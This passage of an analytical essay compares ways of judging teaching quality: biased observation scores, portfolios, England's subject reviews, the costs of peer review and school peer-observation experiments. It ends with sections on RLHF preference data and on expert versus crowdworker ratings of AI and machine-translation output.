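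In Chicago's middle grades, where evaluators and pupils rated teachers in the same schools, having a class one standard deviation stronger raised evaluators' scores by about .13 of a standard deviation and pupils' scores by about .15. Both groups apparently gave teachers credit for having a strong class, the same shared error that appeared in van der Lans's Dutch data.

Yet pupils' surveys put teachers of low-achieving classes at less of an overall disadvantage than observations did. When Delgado and Sartain simulated an adjustment for the class taught, Black teachers rose by 8.3 percentile points relative to white teachers on observation scores, but by less than one point on the surveys. Replacing the pupils' judgement with the principal's would have put those teachers at a greater disadvantage.

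### Which remedies work?

Outside observers are most useful against bias from friendship, grudges and reputation. Godbout-Kinney and Watson compared four universities and found that New South Wales actively manages conflicts of interest and British Columbia requires reviewers to disclose them. They found no such rule at Toronto or Texas A&M. British Columbia also calls for at least one reviewer from another discipline. But the makeup of a class can still influence outsiders. The MET raters, who were trained outsiders, gave lower scores in English lessons with more minority pupils.

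Standard forms and training have not prevented gaps either. LA School Report notes that Tennessee's system was well established, with standard scoring guides and trained observers. According to Chalkbeat's *Tennessee study*, the researchers recommend regularly training school leaders on possible sources of bias, but this remedy is untested. Training takes time and money, so it would be worth testing whether it narrows the gaps before adopting it.

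Using several observers, as Kane and Staiger recommend, reduces the effect of one strict or friendly colleague. It does less to correct an assumption that all the observers share, such as that a noisy class is badly taught. In the districts that Whitehurst and colleagues studied, going from one observation to five raised the year-to-year correlation of observation scores from .34 to .60, but raised their correlation with the next year's value-added only from .13 to .17.

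The remaining option is to adjust observation scores for differences between classes, as value-added models already do. When Whitehurst and colleagues adjusted for pupils' race, sex, poverty, special needs and status as English learners, teachers of weak and strong classes had much more similar chances of a top score. About half of all teachers moved to a different tenth of the ranking. But the correlation between observation scores and value-added in an adjacent year fell from .20 to .09, so the adjustment seems to have removed useful information along with the bias. When Delgado and Sartain adjusted scores in Chicago for achievement and behaviour, the corresponding correlation fell only from .23 to .21.

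The right size for an adjustment is also uncertain. Black teachers in Chicago had classes about .9 of a standard deviation lower on Delgado and Sartain's measure. Their comparison of the same teachers in different years implies that each standard deviation lowers a teacher's score by .07 of a standard deviation. If so, the disadvantage is about .06 of a standard deviation, or two to three percentile points. With the larger middle-grade effect of .13, it would be about five points. Their simulated gain of 8.3 points is larger because it removes the whole association between class and score, including any part that exists because better teachers get better classes. Delgado and Sartain warn that this could over-correct. If weaker classes get worse teaching, as Gill and colleagues think possible, an adjustment would also hide a problem that the school ought to fix.

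Steinberg suggests a simpler measure for schools, a rolling average over several years. It would reduce the effect of one difficult class, but it wouldn't help a lecturer who teaches a difficult class every year, such as a compulsory statistics course.

A university could compare that lecturer only with others who teach compulsory courses, but most departments have too few such lecturers to work out a fair adjustment. In a simulation by Whitehurst and colleagues, value-added scores for a district of five teachers correlated at only .08 from one year to the next when the adjustment came from the district's own data, and at .20 when it came from a much larger population. Observation scores showed the same problem. A small department would need to pool its records with other departments or universities, and they would all first have to use the same form.

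## Do portfolios and outside reviewers judge teaching better?

A score from a classroom visit depends on the day, the students in the room and the colleague who observes. Reading a teacher's course documents removes the dependence on the day, because a syllabus or an exam covers a whole term. Several colleagues can also read the same file without attending a lecture. Reviewers from other institutions should be less swayed by friendship and reputation. Universities have tried both document review and outside reviewers, and England tried outside review on a very large scale.

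### What goes into a portfolio

*Survey of 12 Strategies to Measure Teaching Effectiveness* (Berk, 2005) traces the university teaching portfolio to a committee of the Canadian Association of University Teachers. In 1975 the committee's chair argued that academics should prepare their own evidence of good teaching, and the guide that followed recommended 49 kinds of evidence.

Berk reduces the contents of a teaching portfolio to three parts. The first describes what the person teaches, including thesis supervision and new courses. The second is a five-to-ten-page reflection on their teaching philosophy and methods. The third is an appendix of evidence: syllabuses, handouts, exams, samples of student work, videos of classes, and ratings from students, colleagues and former students. Berk calls the portfolio a "monster self-evaluation" and recommends it mainly for promotion and tenure decisions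 because it takes so long to prepare.

American schools began using portfolios to assess and reward teachers in the 1990s, and many districts had them by the early 2000s, according to AIR's *Uncommon Measures Teacher Portfolios* (2015). AIR mentions studies that link portfolios to better teaching and larger gains for pupils, particularly portfolios that teachers submit for certification by the National Board for Professional Teaching Standards. But teachers may well improve by assembling a portfolio even if nobody can rank them accurately by reading it.

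Members of university promotion committees usually have no time to study a candidate's teaching themselves. Centra, in *Faculty Teaching, Assessment of*, suggests that a small group of colleagues should read the portfolio, collect any further evidence they need and send the committee a report with a recommendation.

Reviewers may score a portfolio with a rubric, a grid that describes weak, adequate and strong work on each criterion. McMaster University's *Approaching Individual Portfolio Evaluations* refers reviewers to several rubrics, including one from the University of British Columbia with six categories. McMaster endorses none over the others, so two departments could choose different rubrics and give the same portfolio different scores.

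### What a visit cannot show

Suppose a biology syllabus says that students will learn to design experiments, but the exam tests only definitions. An observer could attend every lecture without discovering this, while a colleague who compared the syllabus with the exam would notice within minutes. Centra lists other questions that reviewers can answer from documents, such as whether assignments are well defined and whether students' work matches the aims of the course. Marked essays also show how demanding the teacher's standards are and how useful the comments might be to a student.

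Berk describes a review of teaching materials as less subjective and more reliable than peer observation, but gives no figures. There is some reason to expect greater reliability, because in the school studies a large part of the error in observation scores came from differences between one teacher's lessons, and a file that covers the whole term has much less of that error. Readers may still judge the same file differently. Documents also provide little evidence of whether the teacher can explain anything, unless the file includes a video, and the teacher has probably chosen which class it shows.

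### Do readers agree?

Centra cites a 1987 study by Lewis Root in which a small group of colleagues, using several kinds of evidence, made reliable and valid assessments of university teaching. Berk calls early estimates of how reliably committees judge portfolios "encouraging". Neither gives a number, so it is hard to say how much better these judgements were than those based on classroom visits.

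Llabre and Forgan's *The Agreement and Structure of Colleague Ratings* (1985) compared a single overall rating of academics by their colleagues with separate ratings of four areas of their work. The average of four colleagues' ratings was reliable when they rated the areas separately. If "reliable" means a reliability of .80, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of .50 between two colleagues' ratings, nearly twice the .26 that Centra found for classroom visits. But the ratings mainly reflected research and publications, and teaching to a lesser extent, so much of the agreement may have been about research.

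In *Cognitive representations in raters' assessment of teacher portfolios* (2005), six raters assessed 18 portfolios by schoolteachers and reached satisfactory agreement on 12. The raters differed only slightly in overall severity, so a few strict markers can't account for the weaker agreement on the other six. Some portfolios were evidently harder to agree on than others, which is a problem for a university because the choice of raters could affect some teachers' results much more than others'.

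Postgraduate certificate courses often train new academics to teach. *Using portfolios for assessment* (2007) studied one that assessed them by portfolio, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. It compared markers over eight intakes and attributed the main problems to a lack of standardisation, not to portfolio marking being inherently unreliable. As with classroom observers, differences in strictness matter most when a committee compares files marked by different people. Having all the readers score the same few sample files beforehand would reveal these differences, but it takes time, and the Higher Education Academy's *Efficient assessment of portfolios* (2006) warns that attempts to raise reliability multiply the cost.

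### When the ratings are in the file

Portfolio reviewers may agree with students because they have read the students' ratings. Quinlan (2002), in *Inside the peer review process*, asked seven academics to think aloud as they reviewed a colleague's portfolio for a biochemistry course. The reviewers compared the teacher's practice with their own experience, with what other colleagues did and with traditional ways of teaching such a course. They also used what they already knew about the teacher. The documents that mattered most to them were the student evaluations, the syllabus and the teacher's reflective commentary.

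The reasoning of Quinlan's seven reviewers suggests that reputation and a preference for familiar methods can influence a portfolio review much as they influence a classroom visit. But seven people reading one portfolio can't show how academics in general behave, and Quinlan studied how they reasoned, not whether they were right. The student ratings are a further problem, because the university wants the review to check them.

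The invented example from earlier shows how large this problem could be. In that example, the students' score is learning plus charm, each with a variance of 1. Suppose a reader who sees only the course documents gives a score of learning plus noise, where the noise has a variance of 1.5. A reader who also sees the ratings gives them some weight, and the university then averages that reader's score with the ratings.

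| Weight the reader gives the ratings | Reader's correlation with the ratings | Final average, correlation with learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | .45 | .78 |
| Half | .83 | .78 |
| Four-fifths | .98 | .74 |
| All | 1.00 | .71 |

A reader who gives the ratings half the weight barely harms the final score, but the apparent agreement between reader and students rises from .45 to .83. A committee could easily mistake this for strong confirmation. If the reader relies more heavily on the ratings, the final score loses most of what the reader could have added, and the agreement looks even stronger.

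Berk recommends combining three or more sources because each usually has different weaknesses. The table shows why a thick portfolio may contain fewer independent sources than it seems to, especially if the colleagues who wrote letters for it had also seen the ratings. Berk's advice on peer ratings is also hard to follow, because it rules them out for personnel decisions but includes them in a portfolio meant primarily for those decisions.

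### Do portfolio scores match anything else?

van der Schaaf, Stokking and Verloop (2023), in *De validiteit van het beoordelen van docentcognities en docentgedrag in docentportfoliobeoordelingen*, compared portfolio scores with students' views in Dutch schools. Eighteen experienced teachers of social sciences described how they taught research skills. Two trained raters scored each file on eight standards, and 317 students rated their teachers' behaviour in class on a questionnaire.

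Teachers whose portfolios showed that they chose methods to suit their students' abilities had significantly higher ratings from students. So a portfolio can reflect what happens in the classroom, at least when teachers write about one specific part of their work and trained raters score it.

The result is tentative because the study covered only 18 teachers and used eight standards. If the researchers tested each standard separately at the usual 5 percent level, and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant by chance about a third of the time. The study also used students' opinions as the outcome, so it tells little to a university that doubts its student ratings. That university would need to know whether teachers with better portfolios have students who learn more.

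Inglis sees no "reason to suppose" that portfolios and the analysis of teaching materials are better than observation or student ratings. This judgement reflects a lack of evidence, since no large study has compared portfolio scores with later learning as the MET project did for observation. Portfolios could therefore be better or worse than observation.

### The teacher chooses the evidence

Everybody puts their best work in a portfolio, but this helps some teachers more than others, even if all are honest. Suppose two lecturers teach equally well, one with 30 students and the other with 100, and each submits the three best essays from a course. If essay quality follows a bell curve, the best three of 100 will on average be about half a standard deviation better than the best three of 30, so the lecturer with the larger class will seem to be the better teacher.

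A committee can avoid this by choosing the essays, either at random or by asking for one each from the top, middle and bottom of the class. A random sample would also show how the teacher treats weak students, which few teachers would volunteer.

The reflective statement is harder to control because it partly tests how well somebody writes about teaching. A fluent writer who has read the right books on education could probably produce a better statement than a good teacher who has not. Readers can ask for evidence for each claim, but the teacher supplies that evidence too. Jonathan Tummons, an education researcher at Durham University, studied how people compile portfolios on a part-time course for teachers and trainers at further education colleges in northern England. He argues that the validity and reliability of portfolio assessment are open to dispute.

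The successful funding application for e-Proofs was in effect a small portfolio. Nothing in it was dishonest, but all its evidence was favourable.

### England's subject reviews

Between 1993 and 2001, panels of outside academics reviewed every subject at the publicly funded universities and colleges of England and Northern Ireland. The funding council ran the reviews until 1998, when the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) took over. QAA's *Learning from subject review 1993-2001* (2003) reports 2,904 visits in 62 subject areas and more than 5,700 trained subject reviewers. The original purposes included checking that publicly funded education was satisfactory, publishing information about it and rewarding excellence.

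From 1995, reviewers graded six aspects of each department's work from 1 to 4, which gave a total out of 24:

- what the courses covered and how they fitted together
- how staff taught and assessed students
- how well students progressed and what they achieved
- the help and advice that students received
- libraries, equipment and other learning resources
- how the department checked and improved its own work

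Only the second directly concerned teaching, so a department with an excellent library and a good tutoring system could get a high total without outstanding lectures.

The reviewers approved 99 percent of provision at the first attempt, so only about 30 visits ended in anything else. Nearly all the teaching may have been satisfactory, but approval was almost no help to a prospective student choosing between departments. The scores out of 24 were supposed to be more informative, but they became less so as they rose. Times Higher Education's *TQA devalued by grade rises* (2001) gives the share of departments with at least 22 points, the usual threshold for "excellent".

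| Review round | Departments with 22 or more out of 24 |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 24.8 percent |
| 1996–98 | 33.9 percent |
| 1998–2000 | 60.5 percent |

Only five of almost 4,000 grades in the last of these rounds were 1s, the lowest grade. An earlier analysis by Lancaster University, which Times Higher Education also reported, found that 6 percent of departments received full marks in 1996–98, compared with 13.2 percent of the first 197 in the next round.

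John Randall, the QAA's chief executive, insisted that the higher grades reflected better teaching. Geoffrey Alderman, a former reviewer who by then trained institutions to maximise their scores, called the rise "the triumph of exam technique over genuine ability". Both men had an interest in their own explanation, Alderman a commercial one and Randall an institutional one. Roger Cook, who carried out the analysis with the newspaper, thought that better teaching and better technique had both contributed. Reviewers judged each department against aims it had written itself, so a department could gain marks by learning to write aims it was sure to meet.

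The QAA found that departments had become more self-critical and more systematic in how they designed and taught courses. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the QAA ran the reviews itself, and departments preparing for inspection would also produce good paperwork. Problems with unclear aims persisted throughout the cycle, however, so not every department had mastered the technique that Cook described.

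The rounds also covered different subjects, so if reviewers in some subjects were more generous, scores could rise from one round to the next without any department improving or any reviewer becoming more lenient. Reviewers' generosity does seem to have varied by subject. In veterinary medicine, 12 reviewers gave four departments 23 of a possible 24 top grades, while in organismal biosciences only 47 percent of grades were the highest possible. The Lancaster analysis found better grades in smaller subjects, where reviewers are more likely to know the people they are judging.

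Size can't be the whole explanation. Times Higher Education's *'Excellent' grades questioned* reports that excellent ratings were also very common in psychology, where reviewers inspected 43 departments, and much rarer in nursing and media studies. Money probably played some part. In 1998–2000, old universities averaged 22.33 points, while the former polytechnics and other institutions that had become universities since 1992 averaged 21.58. The gap is less than one grade on one aspect. Learning resources was one of the six aspects, so the scoring gave richer universities an advantage.

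Nobody moderated the grades by having a second group check samples to make sure a 4 meant the same in every subject. *Recounting the scores* (Cook, Butcher and Raeside, 2006) adjusted the grades for differences between subjects and for inflation over time, and the adjusted scores differed significantly from the originals. By then, most published league tables had used the original scores, so a university could rank lower because reviewers had visited its departments early or because it taught subjects with strict reviewers.

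England had no national student survey until 2005, so these reviewers had no national student ratings to overrule. Their written comments may have been more useful than their grades. The QAA lists repeated concerns about assessment methods that did not match what students were supposed to learn, poor feedback on students' work, and weak use of external examiners, the academics from other universities who check a department's marking. Reviewers can see such problems in documents more easily than students can, and a department can act on them without knowing whether it deserved 21 points or 23.

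### Panels with student data, and inspectors without lesson grades

England later combined student data with expert judgement in the Teaching Excellence Framework. For the first ratings, in 2017, assessors formed a provisional view of each university from statistics that included national student survey results. They then read a written submission from the university before the panel chose a rating of gold, silver or bronze.

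The assessors therefore had the same problem as a colleague who reads the student ratings at the front of a portfolio. Before they saw anything else, they knew the verdict they were supposed to check, and most of the new evidence came from an institution that wanted a higher rating. To test whether the submissions helped, a separate group could rate them without seeing the statistics, and those ratings could be checked for whether they predicted anything about students' later progress that the statistics had missed. Counting how often the panel departed from its provisional view would not show this, since a panel can change its mind because of good writing as well as good evidence.

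Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools in England, stopped grading individual lessons in 2014, although its inspectors still watch them. Research on school observation supports that decision. The average reliability of a single visit is .39, so a score from one visit correlates at about .62 (the square root of .39) with the score a teacher would get over many visits and observers. If scores follow a bell curve, one visit would put only about 71 percent of teachers in the correct half, even if the score over many visits is taken as correct. Some teachers would have had the grade from such a visit on their record.

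The same visits can still support a judgement about the school, because good and bad days largely cancel out over twenty lessons by twenty teachers. An inspector's leniency does not cancel out, so schools can be compared fairly only if inspectors apply the same standard.

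## What does expert review cost, and what does it return?

Peer observation mainly takes staff time. Suppose a colleague spends 50 minutes in a lecturer's class, 10 minutes getting there and back, 30 minutes writing a report and 30 minutes discussing it with the lecturer, for a total of two hours per visit. Weston and colleagues found that one observer needed eleven visits to describe a mathematics course reliably, which would take the colleague 22 hours. A department of 30 that reviewed one course per lecturer this way would need 660 hours of observers' time, or about three working days per person. The lecturers being observed would spend another 165 hours in the discussions.

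If 25 students each spend ten minutes on a questionnaire, they spend about four hours in total, and the university doesn't pay for that time. Godbout-Kinney and Watson allow 15 to 20 minutes per student, which raises the total to six to eight hours. They estimate that a peer review takes anywhere from hours to days.

Two visits take four hours of colleagues' time. If two different people made them, the average of their scores would have a reliability of about .67 if they agreed as closely as Hillsborough's school administrators did, or .41 if they agreed only as closely as the university colleagues Centra studied. The class's average rating has a reliability of about .88 for the same number of hours.

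Review by colleagues compares better with student ratings when time is counted over several years, because students rate every course. If each of the 30 lecturers teaches four courses a year, their students spend 500 hours a year on questionnaires. A 660-hour review once every five years averages 132 hours a year, so even a very thorough review can take less time than student ratings if it is done rarely.

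Training can take as much time as the visits. Weston and colleagues describe one observation form whose developers trained for three days. Another form, designed to need less training, took an hour and a half of video practice and then trial visits. Three days of training for all 30 lecturers would take about 675 hours. Training only six of them would take 135 hours, but each of the six would then have to make 55 visits.

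### What schools have spent

Burgess, Rawal and Taylor (2020), in *Teacher peer observation and student test scores*, costed a programme in English secondary schools in which teachers watched each other for about 20 minutes at a time. They allowed each of the two teachers 20 minutes for the lesson, 20 for preparation and travel, and 60 for discussion afterwards. A third teacher covered the observer's class for 40 minutes. One 20-minute observation therefore took four hours of staff time, or £100 at £25 an hour.

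The estimate is deliberately high because it includes the observed teacher's class time, which would have been spent teaching anyway, and cover for observers, some of whom came in a free period and didn't need it. Without these, the visit takes three hours. The same method gives three and a half hours for a 50-minute university class, so the department's 330 visits would take 1,155 hours, not counting written reports. Most of the increase comes from longer discussions, which are the part most likely to help the lecturer.

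Including training and equipment, the programme cost just under £450 per teacher per year, about 1.1 percent of an average salary. Roughly three-quarters of this went on training, tablet computers and software, so the yearly cost would fall if a school continued the programme. Burgess and colleagues suggest schools might manage without the tablets and software.

*Teacher Observation* (Worth, Sizmur and colleagues, 2017), the programme's independent evaluation, put the cost at about £4,000 per school per year over three years. That figure includes £2,500 for the yearly software licence but excludes staff time and tablets. A university that used a paper form would save most of the money but would need the same amount of staff time.

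Professional evaluators cost far more. Cincinnati's schools spent about $7,500 per teacher, at least ten times the English cost, on a programme with four observations a year. The cost was high mostly because the schools employed highly trained former teachers as observers.

### How universities cope

Universities keep the cost of review down by requiring few classroom visits. *Peer Review of Teaching* (2024), from the University of Oregon's Lundquist College of Business, bases each review on one class, which the reviewer must watch for at least an hour. Candidates for tenure or for promotion to full professor need three reviews in their file. Associate professors are reviewed at least every other year and full professors every three years.

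The reviewer also reads the syllabus and other course materials, fills in a long standard form and meets the lecturer to discuss it. Suppose this takes three hours, and a department has ten people at each rank and reviews each assistant professor three times over six years. The department would spend about 40 hours a year on about 13 reviews.

Indiana University has put more effort into preparing its reviewers. Since 2019, about a hundred of its academics have taken a voluntary year-long course, with five one-hour sessions in the autumn. In the spring, each participant observes two colleagues from other disciplines and is observed by two. Administrators had complained that letters for promotion files were full of praise but short on detail. The course prepares reviewers to write a promotion letter after observing a single class, provided they also study the syllabus and talk to the lecturer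 before and after the class.

Reading the syllabus partly makes up for having fewer classroom visits. Weston and colleagues found that a syllabus or schedule is a better guide than visits to how often a course includes group work or presentations, though it can't show how well the lecturer explains things.

The table estimates how reliable a score would be under each institution's arrangements. The middle column uses the figures for Hillsborough administrators. The last column uses the agreement between colleagues in Centra's university study, and slightly overestimates reliability because those colleagues each made two visits.

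| Arrangement | Reliability, Hillsborough figures | Reliability, Centra's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana's course: one class, one reviewer | .51 | .26 at most |
| Toronto: two classes, one observer | .58 | .26 |
| British Columbia, New South Wales and Texas A&M: two reviewers, one class each | .67 | .41 |
| Oregon's business college: three reviews by the same colleague | .61 | about .26 |
| Oregon's business college: three reviews by different colleagues | .76 | .51 |

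None of these reaches .80, the standard Weston and colleagues used. Reaching it would take four different observers by the Hillsborough figures and twelve by Centra's, which is 8 to 24 hours per lecturer at two hours a visit. Oregon's department heads can get much closer to it without spending more hours by appointing a different reviewer each time.

Some decisions don't need a score that reliable. Oregon's reviewers must tell the department head at once if they see serious problems with the teaching. One visit may be enough to discover that a lecturer is unprepared or is insulting students, although it gives little evidence of which of two competent lecturers is better. Oregon's policy also lets lecturers have factual errors in the report corrected, but not negotiate the rest.

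Administration adds to the cost. New South Wales has a central office that trains reviewers and keeps a list of them, and applicants must attend a workshop that runs only at certain times of year. British Columbia lets departments decide whether they can find reviewers in the lecturer's own discipline, and offers a wider pool if they can't.

### Does being observed improve teaching?

A visit may help a teacher even if the score is too unreliable for a promotion committee. The English school programme tested this on a large scale. Its organisers recruited 82 secondary schools in poor areas and ran the programme in a randomly chosen half of them from 2014 to 2016. Mathematics and English teachers scored each other on the Framework for Teaching, and the scores had no formal consequences. The outcome measured was pupils' GCSE results.

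Two teams analysed the experiment and reached different conclusions. Burgess and colleagues, who designed the programme, found that pupils in schools that received it scored .073 of a standard deviation higher. Worth and colleagues found a difference of −.01 (confidence interval −.08 to .06) and concluded that the programme had no effect on attainment.

In *Don't jump to conclusions on teacher peer observation*, an article in Schools Week, Burgess blamed the second result on low participation. A third of the teachers meant to take part were not involved in any observation, and the grant included no money to cover their classes. Low participation could explain a small effect, but not why the two analyses disagree, because both compare all the schools offered the programme with all those that were not.

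The results for each year explain most of the disagreement.

| Pupils took GCSEs in | Burgess and colleagues | Worth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, after one year of the programme | .106 | English .11, mathematics .06 |
| 2016, after two years | .037 | English .01, mathematics −.02 |

Both teams found a larger effect in 2015 than in 2016. Burgess and colleagues combined the two years, whereas Worth and colleagues had chosen the 2016 exams as their main test before the programme began, because those pupils would have had two years of it. The simple average of Worth and colleagues' four figures is .04, so the two teams' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. The remaining difference may be due to the teams using different statistical models and adjusting for different pupil characteristics.

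There are three reasons to be wary of the 2015 result. Many primary schools had boycotted the 2010 national tests, so the researchers had poorer information about this group's earlier attainment. One year of the programme also appeared to do more good than two, which is odd. In the summer of 2015, pupils a year younger in the same schools did slightly worse than the comparison group on specially written tests, by .15 of a standard deviation in reading and .09 in mathematics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and more than half the pupils had no score.

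Worth and colleagues also ran 24 analyses, and only the one for English in 2015 was significant. They calculate a 71 percent chance of at least one significant result if the programme had no effect.

But the evaluation could reliably detect only an effect of about .11 or more, so it doesn't show that observation is useless and could easily have missed a real gain of .04. Nearly three-quarters of the comparison schools were also doing some peer observation beforehand, so the experiment may have compared a structured scheme with an informal one. Burgess and colleagues describe peer observation as uncommon in those schools, but the evaluators' survey of teachers there suggests otherwise. On this evidence, a small benefit and no benefit both seem plausible to me.

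Even a small benefit could be worth the money. Burgess and colleagues estimate that the programme cost about £50 per pupil and raised the share of pupils with good grades in both subjects by 3.1 percentage points. That is about £1,600 for each extra pupil who got those grades. They compare this with earlier research that valued five good GCSEs at about £100,000 over a lifetime. If the true effect were half as large, the cost would still be only about £3,200 per extra pupil. But the 3.1-point gain is uncertain (p = .085), and if the true effect is zero, the only return was whatever the teachers valued in the programme.

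### Who benefits, and from how many visits?

The experiment also assigned teachers at random to watch, to be watched or to do both. Pupils of teachers who only watched scored .057 of a standard deviation higher than pupils of teachers who were only watched (confidence interval −.016 to .130). The groups also differed somewhat at the start, with more poor pupils in the watched teachers' classes. The result doesn't establish that observers gain more than the teachers they watch, but it is evidence against the worry that observers' own pupils lose out.

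Observers could pick up ideas from a colleague's lesson, and they had to learn the form's criteria for good teaching. In interviews, nearly all the evaluators said that watching others had made them think about their own practice. This is a reason to use colleagues, even though outsiders are less likely to be swayed by friendship or reputation. A university that hires professional observers pays more and loses whatever its own staff would have learned by observing.

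Burgess and colleagues found larger gains among weaker teachers, which fits the idea that teachers were learning new skills. Teachers were less sure of the benefits. In the evaluators' survey, 40 percent of those who had been observed agreed it had improved their practice, while only 27 percent of all respondents thought pupils had benefited. Some teachers objected to leaving their exam classes to watch someone else's. One new teacher, who had only one GCSE class, had observers in almost every lesson and felt they distracted the pupils.

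More visits did not seem to help. The organisers asked one department in each school for six observations per teacher per year and the other for twelve. The schools managed averages of 1.6 and 2.9, and Burgess and colleagues found a difference in pupils' results of only −.002. Perhaps the training and the first visit produce most of the benefit, or perhaps the programme has no benefit. The result can't show whether eleven visits would help, since hardly any school came near that number.

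Burgess and colleagues list three other school programmes with similar results. During the year their teachers were observed, pupils' mathematics results improved by .045 of a standard deviation in the programme with one visit, .054 with two and .052 with four. The .052 figure comes from Taylor and Tyler's (2012) study of experienced teachers in Cincinnati's primary and middle schools, where estimates of the gain range from .05 to .11. Those teachers continued to do better after their evaluation year, so they had probably learned something and were not just making an effort for the observer.

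In these three programmes, unlike the English one, the scores had formal consequences, so incentives may account for part of the gain. Schools also did not choose the teachers at random. Worth and colleagues cite a four-year evaluation of a similar programme in Chicago that combined regular observation with performance pay. The programme kept more teachers in their schools but had no noticeable effect on pupils' achievement.

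If the pattern holds in universities, the two purposes of observation need very different amounts of staff time. One or two visits with a proper discussion may give a lecturer most of the benefit and take perhaps four to seven hours. A dependable score for a promotion committee takes several more visits by different people, and the lecturer may learn little from the extra ones. But all these experiments were in schools, where teachers follow a set syllabus towards an external exam. A lecturer who designs a course alone may have more to learn from a colleague than a schoolteacher does, or less.

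### Cheaper ways to observe

Short visits save less time than they seem to, because watching is only part of the work. In the two-hour visit above, the colleague watches for 50 minutes. Cutting this to 15 minutes reduces the total work by only 29 percent, to 85 minutes. In Hillsborough, a 15-minute score was only about 60 percent as reliable as a score for a whole lesson.

Suppose a department can spare six hours per lecturer and sends a different colleague each time. On the Hillsborough figures, three full visits would give a reliability of .76, and four short ones only .64. If colleagues skipped the report and the discussion and spent just five minutes filling in a form, the six hours would cover five full visits or twelve short ones, and either would give a reliability of about .84. But few departments could find twelve observers for one lecturer, and without a discussion the lecturer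 would learn almost nothing from the observers.

Gargani and Strong's six-item observation form, which did well in small trials on school lessons, takes about four hours to learn. Training 30 lecturers to use it would take about 120 hours in total, compared with 675 hours for a three-day course.

Video removes the travel and timetable clashes that made the English programme hard to organise. Several people can score the same recording, including people at another university who have never met the lecturer. But as Weston and colleagues point out, someone still has to watch it, and a fixed camera can miss much of what students are doing. Scores from recordings can also be less reliable than scores from live visits.

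Language models could also replace most classroom observation. Many universities already record their lectures, and a model could score the transcript of every class in a term with very little staff time. This would largely remove the error that comes from observing only a few classes.

Scoring every class with a model would not correct the model's own biases. Like a single observer who attends every class, a model that overrates fluent speakers will do so every week. If its biases varied as much from teacher to teacher as a Hillsborough administrator's, the reliability of its scores could not rise much above .67, however many classes it scored. Comparing scores from the two halves of the term would not reveal the problem, because the same biases would affect both.

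The model's scores can be checked against those of trained observers, but errors in the observers' scores limit how closely the two can agree. Suppose two trained observers' scores for the same lessons correlate at .50. If their errors are unrelated, even a perfect measure of the lesson would correlate at only .71 (the square root of .50) with either observer's scores. A model whose scores correlated at .50 with one observer's would agree with that observer as well as the second observer does.

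The model could also reach that figure by repeating the observers' mistakes, especially if it was trained on their scores. If the observers marked teachers down because of the pupils in their classes, for example, the model could well do the same. The MET recordings would allow a better test, because researchers also know how much the teachers' later, randomly assigned classes learned. A model that predicted this learning better than the observers did would be worth using even where it disagreed with them.

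## Do experts judge AI output better than crowdworkers?

Chatbot developers train their chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, so, like universities, they must decide whose ratings to collect. Expert raters have training or professional experience in the subject. Crowdworkers need no such expertise and are paid by the task or hour to label or compare outputs, usually online.

### How ratings shape a model

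A language model first learns to predict the next words in a vast amount of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe. The main method of improving it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the simplest version:

1. Raters rank several of the model's possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
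2. If several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The records from the first step are preference data. In the third step, developers commonly assume that if the reward model gives two answers the scores a and b, a rater will prefer the first with probability

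1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred by a rater. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88 percent chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

Preference data show which answer raters liked better, but not whether either answer was good, because only the difference between scores matters. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

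Suppose raters give an answer an extra half point for sounding confident, whether or not it is right. The reward model will learn this bias, and the fourth step will then make the language model sound more confident. As with lenient marking, more ratings won't correct the error, but here the error also changes the model's behaviour.

Developers also use ratings to compare finished models. On the public website Arena, for example, users see two answers and choose the better one or call a tie.

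According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, but no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an explanation of how it collected them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the feedback comes from experts.

### How close is the parallel with teaching?

Crowdworkers are like students in that they are numerous, fairly cheap and usually not expert in what they judge. Expert raters are like colleagues, who know the subject but have little time. Crowdworkers and experts can also make the same errors, as can students and colleagues, for instance if a fluent explanation impresses everybody.

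But students are the people the teaching is for, and they have spent a term trying to learn from the teacher. Crowdworkers are often not the users, and may spend a minute on an answer to somebody else's question without ever finding out whether the advice worked. Student ratings therefore have some advantages that don't carry over to crowdworkers' ratings, such as coming from people who know whether the teacher helped when they were stuck.

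Experts are in a better position to judge AI output than teaching. A visiting colleague sees only a small part of a course, but an expert can read a chatbot's whole answer as many times as necessary. Sampling is a problem only when the expert has to judge the model rather than a single answer, since the model may do well on one question and badly on the next.

### Translations

The clearest comparison comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same sentences in news translations from a 2020 competition. Both groups used a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, including two or three by humans. The table shows some of the average scores.

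| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| English to German, professionals' top machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Chinese to English, professionals' top machine | 5.04 | 4.03 |
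| Chinese to English, crowdworkers' top machine | 5.11 | 3.98 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, which the crowdworkers did not do for either language pair. For English to German, the two groups' rankings of the ten sets still correlated at .94, and the main difference was that the crowdworkers' scores were bunched together. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only .33. Noise may explain part of this low correlation, because only one crowdworker rated each sentence, compared with three professionals.

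The crowdworkers seem to have underrated translations that were correct but not literal. Linguists had produced the human paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. The result was still correct but further from the original wording, and the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translation systems. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

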